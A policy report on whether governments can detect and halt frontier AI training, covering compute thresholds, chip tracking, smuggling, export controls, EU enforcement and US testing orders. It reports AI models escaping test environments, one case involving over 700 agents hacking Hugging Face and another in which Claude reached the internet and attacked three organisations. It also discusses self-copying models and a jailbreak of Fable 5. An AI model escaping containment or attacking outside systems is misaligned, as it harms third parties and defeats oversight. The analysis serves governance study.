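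Time is another difficulty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has gaps. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a state gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can survive an attack and strike back. Nobody has identified a similar point for AI, so the leading states might always have a reason to want more.

Better inspections would not remove that reason. South Korea stopped when the United States promised to keep protecting it, and South Africa stopped when its enemies withdrew. Both cases fit Koonin's view that states keep agreements when they give up little by doing so. No outside power can offer the United States or China protection from the other's AI. They would need a different motive to stop, such as fear of losing control of their own systems, and even then each would want evidence that the other had stopped.

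## Whether governments can find and stop frontier AI training

Inspectors checking that a country had stopped building more capable AI would probably start by counting its chips, but people disagree about how many chips it takes to train a dangerous model. Koonin writes that a determined actor needs only a credit card and a cloud account, while Peter Barnett thinks training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips.

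### How many chips a training run needs

Koonin and Barnett mostly have different models in mind. The time a training run takes is its training compute divided by the number of chips and by the useful work each chip does per second. An H100 can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it spends part of a training run waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is a more realistic figure. Suppose a frontier model takes 10²⁶ FLOP. With 10,000 chips, the run lasts

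10²⁶ ÷ (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 290 days.

Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a short piece of text. According to Caputo, leading models in early 2025 were trained on around 15 trillion tokens. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on that much text would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixteenth as much as the frontier model.

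| Number of chips | Koonin's model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 31 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 6 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 18 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 2 days | 29 days |

If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, training Koonin's model would cost about $9 million and training the frontier model about $140 million, not counting failed runs and experiments. A well-funded start-up could rent enough chips for the smaller model, although the cloud company would know who was paying. Hardly anyone could rent enough for the larger one without attracting attention.

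Koonin also points out that a training run looks like weather forecasting from outside, and this holds for both models. Satellites and electricity records can reveal a large data centre, but not what its chips are doing. To find out, inspectors would have to go inside or get information from the operator.

Some governments have used training compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Both rules placed extra duties on developers of models above the threshold, but neither prohibited anyone from training a model.

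### A plan for a halt

The most detailed plan for a ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher, Peter Barnett and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join.

The plan starts with compute thresholds:

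- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to submit their code and data and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before training began.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers would need no permission.
- People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

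The ban would also cover models behind the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from its training compute. The low limit also makes enforcement harder. Koonin's model would be about six times over it, so inspectors would have to find the kind of training run that Koonin says they cannot recognise.

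To make that possible, countries would have 120 days to gather their chips in declared data centres. The rule would apply to any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s using faster, less precise arithmetic could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

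Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Larger sites are easier to find partly because they use more electricity. At full power an H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need at least 7 megawatts, while 16 need about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

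New chips would be easier to track than old ones, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them, and two or three companies make most of the special memory these processors need. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Countries outside the agreement generally couldn't buy any. The leading governments could also limit annual production so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

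Inspectors would next have to check what the chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure electricity use and data traffic, and rerun some of an operator's declared work to see whether the results matched. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slower cables between chips could prevent large training runs while letting people use existing models. If inspectors could not tell what a data centre was doing, its operator would have to switch off the chips. Secure chips that reported their own use could eventually replace many inspectors, but Scher and colleagues think these chips might take two to five years to develop.

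The agreement would also restrict research that could make training cheaper or easier to hide. The United States and China would check compliance independently, using their own intelligence services as well as shared inspection reports. Informants could get asylum. If one country suspected a secret site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours.

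The power to conduct challenge inspections would be limited, because every member of the executive council would have to consent. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, much as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto action against itself. A refusal would make the other side suspicious, which might end the agreement without revealing whether anyone had cheated.

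### Barnett's four groups of threats

Barnett's 15 developments that could put a halt out of reach are threats to a plan of this kind. They fall into four groups.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | None | Untracked existing chips, untracked production | Ways to deceive chip monitors |
| Training limits | Algorithmic progress, new kinds of AI | Training across many small sites, failed research limits | None |
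| Dangerous models | Their creation, their release, the release of models that can run themselves | None | None |
| Politics | None | Dependence on AI, changes in the balance of power | Company lobbying, refusal of inspections, weak enforcement |

The danger from untracked chips depends on how many there are, not on their share of the world's total. Most AI computing power is in a few large data centres, but if the total keeps growing, even a small share outside them could be enough for a large training run. Governments might add to the problem by stockpiling chips before a ban or refusing to let inspectors into military data centres.

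Training across many small sites would undermine the 16-chip rule. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s, if they worked together as efficiently as 1,600 chips in one building, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week instead of the two years one cluster would need. Slow connections between sites currently make this kind of training much less efficient, but leading companies and smaller groups are publishing research on improving it. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the 16-chip limit, though a lower limit would bring more ordinary owners under surveillance.

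Once a dangerous model had been created, it would be harder to eliminate, because ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips. Inspectors would then have to monitor how people ran models as well as how they trained them, including on small clusters. A model that could copy itself and obtain its own computing power would be even harder to stop. Barnett cites a RAND report that discusses shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and warns that even these measures might fail.

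Political obstacles look easier to overcome. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep mutual distrust. But technical and political problems are linked. In Barnett's analysis, many of the other developments would make states more likely to refuse inspections. For example, if more chips are missing, inspectors have to search more places, and armies and companies become less willing to accept the searches.

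### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

Algorithmic progress determines how long any compute threshold remains useful. According to Barnett, estimates of the annual fall in the compute needed for a given capability range from threefold to sixtyfold. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take only 10²⁴ after 4.2 years at the threefold rate (ln 100 ÷ ln 3), or after 1.1 years at the sixtyfold rate (ln 100 ÷ ln 60).

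The same calculation shows when unmonitored clusters would become dangerous. Under the assumptions behind the 16-chip rule, 16 H100s can perform about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year. They could produce a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today after 4.8 years if the compute required fell threefold each year, or after 1.3 years if it fell sixtyfold each year. A regulator could respond by lowering the limits, but would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips.

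The estimates probably differ so much because researchers measure different things. One method measures how much compute a new training technique saves in reaching the same accuracy at predicting text. Another compares an older model with a newer one that gets the same test scores from less training compute. The second method also counts gains from better data, refinement after the main training run, and distillation from stronger models, so it should give a higher figure.

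A high estimate may therefore be a better measure of how quickly others can catch up with an existing model than of how quickly anyone could build a stronger one. Under a halt, nobody would be training stronger models to copy from, so distillation would eventually stop helping. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues use the threefold average, but cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold. Another discovery that large would use up nearly two years of a regulator's safety margin.

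Thresholds based on training compute also don't cover the computing power used after training, a weakness Caputo discusses. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer each time someone uses it, so a model under the limit might do dangerous things if its owner had enough chips to run it for a long time. Those chips would probably have to be in a large cluster, so monitors might still find them, but they would have to examine how people used the model.

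### American chip controls as a test

American export controls provide some evidence of how well governments can track chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and tightened the rules a year later to cover chips that companies had designed to fall just below the limits. These controls are meant to hold back one country rather than stop AI development everywhere, and the Chinese government does not want to help enforce them.

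U.S. policy on chip exports has changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system for chip exports, but the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce it. In July the government lifted a ban on selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. In December President Trump also allowed sales of the much stronger H200. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) notes that the Justice Department announced a major operation against chip smuggling on the same day.

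US officials approved the shipment of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Few seem to have arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that a Commerce Department official said in July 2026 that shipments had begun but were very small. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

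Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries, usually legally. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips rented abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. This is the best evidence for Koonin's remark about the cloud account, though the customers include some of China's largest companies.

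A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With that many chips, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would take more than ten years, but training Koonin's model would take eight months.

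Exporters also need licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers likely routes for smuggling. The rule formally abolished the January 2025 system, including its controls on exporting the weights of the most advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### Smuggling and prosecutions

Prosecutors have brought several large cases since 2025:

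- In October 2025 a Houston businessman and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty over the export or attempted export of at least $160 million of Nvidia chips (The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*).
- In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people with smuggling hundreds of Nvidia chips (Maruccia, in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*).
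- In March 2026 they charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer. A company in Southeast Asia had ordered $2.5 billion of servers, of which at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China (AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026)). One of the three has pleaded not guilty, and the company itself was not charged.
- In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over 130 servers with Nvidia's advanced B300 chips (China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026)).
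- In October 2026 American prosecutors charged a California man over more than $300 million of servers (NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*).

Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips are much larger but very uncertain. The think tank Center for a New American Security's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024. Its central estimate was 140,000, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks the smuggled chips could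 use more than 1.5 gigawatts, which Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* equates to as many as 1.5 million recent chips.

Trade statistics also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

The prosecutions seem to cover only a small part of the trade. The three American cases with a stated value total about $970 million. The equivalent of 660,000 H100s would cost about $20 billion at $31,000 each, so these cases would account for roughly 5% of that amount. With Epoch AI's lowest estimate, the share would be 11%. The real shares would be somewhat higher because newer chips provide more computing power for the money, and investigators may be preparing other cases. Even so, a smuggler's chance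 of conviction has probably been low, and in Becker's formula a long sentence makes up for that only if smugglers take it seriously. Enforcement may have had more effect on prices. Expansión cites a report that black-market prices had doubled within a few months by July 2026, though growing demand could also explain that.

This much smuggling would be disastrous for a worldwide halt. Gathered at one site, 660,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in less than five days, and just 1.5% of them would be enough for the 290-day run. Smugglers should get fewer chips through if China joined the halt, because Chinese police would be looking for the same chips as American investigators. But inspectors would also have to find the chips already in China, and the Chinese government may not know where all of them are.

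### How much the controls have slowed China

Chinese models have remained fairly close to American ones. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. It also finds that since January 2026, the best models with public weights, many of them Chinese, have been about four months behind the best closed models.

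Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models vary by measure. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a gap of only 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). That figure comes from a ranking based on which answers people prefer, and people may not notice differences on very difficult tasks. American and British testers found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model from July 2026, was well behind the latest American models in cyber capabilities.

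*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports the Institute for Progress's finding that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, which would normally give it a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers recover roughly half of that by distilling American models, leaving about 6.5 months. China has rejected American accusations about distillation, and its embassy called those against Kimi K3's developer entirely unfounded.

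Export controls are only one cause of the difference in computing power. American companies also have much more money. Heffernan cites a forecast that the largest American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, 7.5 times the $102 billion forecast for their Chinese counterparts. China also struggles to make enough chips. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its leading AI chip, while Chinese customers legally received about a million from Nvidia, according to Epoch AI.

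A rough calculation suggests that the controls might account for a little over a quarter of the 6.5-month gap. If a sixteenfold advantage is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. Suppose that without controls the American advantage in training compute had been 7.5-fold, the same as the advantage in spending. The lead would then be about 9.4 months before distillation and 4.7 months after it. The controls would account for the remaining 1.8 months.

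The true figure could be higher. Chinese companies may spend less partly because they cannot buy the chips they want, and American controls on chipmaking equipment have probably held back Huawei's suppliers. The figure could also be lower, since the United States already had the leading AI companies before the controls began. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls, calls the existing ones "incredibly successful" and says China has stayed close because of talent, loopholes and distillation. The controls have probably delayed Chinese AI by some months, but the evidence does not support a much more exact estimate.

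They have also displaced some of the work. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* describes an analysis of the public weights of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and two other Chinese companies. The weights contain traces of the hardware used in training, and the analysis found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which exporters cannot legally send to China. The developers may have used smuggled chips or rented chips abroad, and they may have done only part of the training on them.

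Tighter enforcement of chip export controls would help the United States less than the number of chips suggests. The Institute for Progress estimates that with no exports and no smuggling in 2026, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China. If the United States had the same advantage in computing power used for training, its lead would grow by about three months, and China could recover half of that through distillation, which means training its models on the outputs of American ones. A government trying to preserve a lead would therefore also have to protect its companies' models from copying.

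### Limits on AI research

Limits on chips stay effective for longer if researchers stop finding ways to train AI with fewer of them. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, governments would ban some research on general-purpose AI and monitor the rest. The restrictions would cover research on more efficient training, training across scattered sites and the design of better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned work. Researchers could still build narrow systems for medical diagnosis, drug discovery or self-driving cars, as long as these did not advance general AI.

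Such a ban would be controversial, as its proponents admit. In the United States, it could face a free-speech challenge like the one Daniel Bernstein brought over encryption software. Officials would also have to decide whether a better way to train a medical system counted as a new medical tool or an advance in general AI.

The number of people to watch depends on how widely inspectors cast the net:

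- In 2025 the head of an Amazon AI laboratory said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with an enormous computing budget to build a frontier model.
- Leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.
- About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.
- The main chip companies employ around a million people.

Governments could plausibly keep in touch with the first two groups. They could track and interview researchers, and place auditors in companies that used to develop frontier AI. They could also pay people to do other work. From 1994, an international centre funded peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists, partly to keep them from selling their skills. Many AI researchers would probably obey a clear law, and those who broke it would find it hard to recruit colleagues or publish their results.

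But a count of today's leading researchers may leave out whoever has the next important idea. Only eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and a small team working on a very different kind of AI might need no unusual equipment. Chip limits would at least make it harder to test new methods on a large scale. A researcher with 16 chips could try a promising idea on small models but might not learn whether it worked on big ones.

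AI systems that can do research would weaken these limits much more. If a model could do the work of a leading researcher and each copy ran on eight chips, a data centre with 10,000 chips could run 1,250 copies, more than the few hundred people now thought critical. Inspectors would learn nothing about these copies from interviews or employment records. They would have to examine what the models were doing, which is harder than detecting a training run. Even an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips could run two copies.

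Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models because, as of August 2025, those models did not clearly seem able to speed up the development of superintelligence. Barnett notes that companies are racing to automate AI research. If their models have become good enough at it, banning training would no longer be enough, and governments would also have to restrict some uses of existing models.

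## What governments have done to frontier AI developers so far

No major government has forbidden its own companies to train a more capable AI model. The European Union can now question and fine developers, the United States has interfered with two model releases, and China decides whether some of its best AI researchers may travel abroad. Most of these measures affect deployment more than development, and several are not binding.

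### The European Union's new powers

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not punish their developers until 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to correct problems and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. Mondaq (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with the percentage setting the limit for large companies.

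A developer with annual sales of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. If the chance of that fine is one in ten, Becker's formula puts the expected penalty at €120 million, or 0.3% of a year's sales. That may not deter a company that expects to earn far more by staying ahead of its rivals. Losing European customers would cost it much more, just as losing its permits hurt Cruise more than its fines did.

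The new powers improved the Commission's bargaining position. In May 2026 the Commission still depended on companies to volunteer access to their best models. OpenAI had offered access to a cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had made no similar offer for Mythos after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which are legally binding. In one set, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they secure the models, how outside experts test them and how the developers monitor them after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

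The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about a more urgent subject, their models' attacks on outside organisations during testing. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two models had created more than 700 agents, programs that act on their own, to carry out the break-in together, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

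The Commission asked both companies about these incidents in October and sent more questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO and other journalists that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires. But the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and Virkkunen said developers sometimes did not know what their agents were doing; the duty to report is of limited use for incidents that a company has not noticed.

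Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month or in January. Two days later, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). So far the new powers have forced developers to answer questions, but there is no sign that these powers have delayed the development or release of a frontier model.

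An investigation would probably begin with an argument about whether the Act applies. It exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during tests, so some lawyers think the incidents fall outside it. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules to testing, but that they do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. If the courts agree, developers will have a legal reason to be more careful with internal tests anywhere in the world; otherwise, a company could do a great deal of dangerous work before the Act applied to it.

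The AI Office is also small. In July its safety team had 38 people and its compliance team 34 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners and researchers complain that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much computing power a developer has used.

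American pressure may make the Commission more cautious. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. Nearly all the developers the AI Office would want to investigate first are American.

### Products that reached Europe late

Older privacy and competition laws caused the best-known delays of AI products in Europe. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy for about four weeks. Three other products were delayed across the EU.

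| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Law in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition |

The law accounts for only part of these gaps, which range from four to 18 months. Meta had planned its European launch for mid-2024, so the dispute with regulators delayed the launch by perhaps nine months. Apple blamed the EU's competition rules, but it also needed time to add European languages. Companies in a dispute with a regulator have some reason to exaggerate the delay it causes.

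Europeans had to wait for these products, but the companies' engineers did not have to stop work. Google, for example, was already developing its next family of models when Bard reached Europe. A regional delay would slow development only if lost sales reduced a company's research budget, and for companies this rich the effect was probably negligible.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

In May 2026 President Trump was about to sign an order on government testing of frontier models. The White House had already invited leading AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). But his AI adviser, David Sacks, persuaded him in a last-minute call to drop it, people familiar with the matter told Mint. This upset Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who feared that AI-led cyberattacks could badly damage banks. Trump said he did not want the government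 to slow innovation.

He signed a very similar order on 2 June. It allowed the government up to 30 days with a new model, down from 90 in the draft. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group.

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the developer and the government can choose those partners together.

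All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing of the development or release of AI models. The order has no effect on training, but it could delay a release by a month if a developer waited the full 30 days, or by less if the developer needed that time for its own tests anyway.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration took the much stronger step of using export control law to bar all foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two versions of the company's newest model. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. This was the first known American use of export controls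 against a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small because several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. But if its tests were right, the government had removed one product while the ability it was worried about remained available in other models.

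Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, although it also blocks more programming requests that are harmless. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on rules for future models and report malicious activity. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, warned that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

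The directive was binding and interrupted deployment, but it did not forbid Anthropic to train new models. It also barred foreign employees from using the company's best model in their work, which might have slowed research if the directive had lasted longer.

A government can quickly force the withdrawal of a model that runs only on its owner's servers. In this case, officials sent one letter and Anthropic complied the same day. They could not do this with Phil Zimmermann's encryption program, and could not do it with a model whose weights people had already downloaded. The suspension may also have encouraged AI work in other countries. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to secure its own AI.

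The government treated OpenAI more mildly. On 25 June, Axios reported that the administration had asked the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. In a memo reported by The Information, the chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer". OpenAI agreed and began the limited release on 26 June. It scheduled the general release for 9 July, about two weeks later (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026).

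OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default" (Fortune, 2026). It is hard to know how free the choice was, because OpenAI may have treated the request much like an order after seeing what happened to its main rival. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had lost its best product after a dispute with the same officials. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

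### A confidential framework and a company accord

Officials finished the testing framework by early August but did not publish it, so outsiders don't know what standard a model has to meet. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even say which models they tested, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

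Some secrecy makes sense, because a detailed test of hacking ability could help hackers. But secrecy also makes the framework's effect impossible to measure. If a developer delayed a release by three weeks after a bad result, the public might never learn of it. In September, a coalition of campaigners asked the president to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Nolan (2026) reports a further worry that officials might quietly be giving some companies a head start.

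On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page agreement with President Trump. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that many developers already had internal safety teams.

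The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they should apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). Unlike the June order, it covers training, so an auditor could in principle discover a problem before a model is finished, but the accord would not require the company to stop.

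Companies sometimes hold back a model without a government request. The day before the accord, OpenAI postponed its Astra 6.1 model because it had failed the company's own safety tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). This counts as restraint, at least temporarily, but OpenAI chose the tests and could have reversed the decision.

### Competition law and a joint slowdown

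One American law may discourage developers from slowing down. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed the same day. Within a week, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI.

The subscribers argue that the companies illegally agreed to compete less, and that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Altman did not think the companies needed to wait for a waiver.

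The case may fail because it is unclear whether public statements of support amount to an agreement, or whether anyone has slowed down. But people who win a lawsuit under American competition law can recover three times their losses, and these companies have many subscribers. That risk gives the companies' lawyers a reason to advise against any specific joint promise, such as a limit on training compute. The accord's promise of regular meetings on standards may carry a similar risk.

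A government waiver would remove this obstacle without forcing anyone to slow down. The president showed little interest. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (2026) quotes him calling the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX".

### State laws and bills in Congress

American states have made more binding rules than the federal government has. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety plan, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These larger developers face fines of up to $1 million for each violation.

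New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer has had to comply with it yet. It will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The legislature's original version would also have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

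Neither law requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. A developer can comply and still train a model as dangerous as it likes, as long as it describes the risks honestly and follows its own plan. The laws could still restrain developers somewhat, because employees, journalists and courts can hold a company to its published plan. The fines are small for these companies. A $1 million penalty is less than 1% of the $140 million it might cost to rent the chips for a single 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

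Other states are going further on inspection. Illinois has introduced compulsory safety audits, and California passed laws in autumn 2026 that create a process for approving AI auditors. By July, legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Most AI bills cover matters such as chatbots, hiring and fake images, and have little to do with frontier development.

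The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override some of them, and reports that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

Two proposals in Washington would give the federal government a larger role. The FRONTIER Act would require strong internal risk management and independent testing, and put a civilian agency in charge. Nolan reports that Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, objects to leaving oversight "buried inside the national security apparatus". The other proposal would require developers to be able to shut down their models in an emergency. Neither had become law by early December 2026, and bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced.

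### Limits on data centres

Local governments have probably blocked more AI infrastructure than any national AI law has. To build a data centre in the United States, a developer usually needs a connection to the electricity grid and local land-use approval, so a county can refuse a site without passing any law about AI. Legislators in New York and several other states have also proposed moratoria on new data centres.

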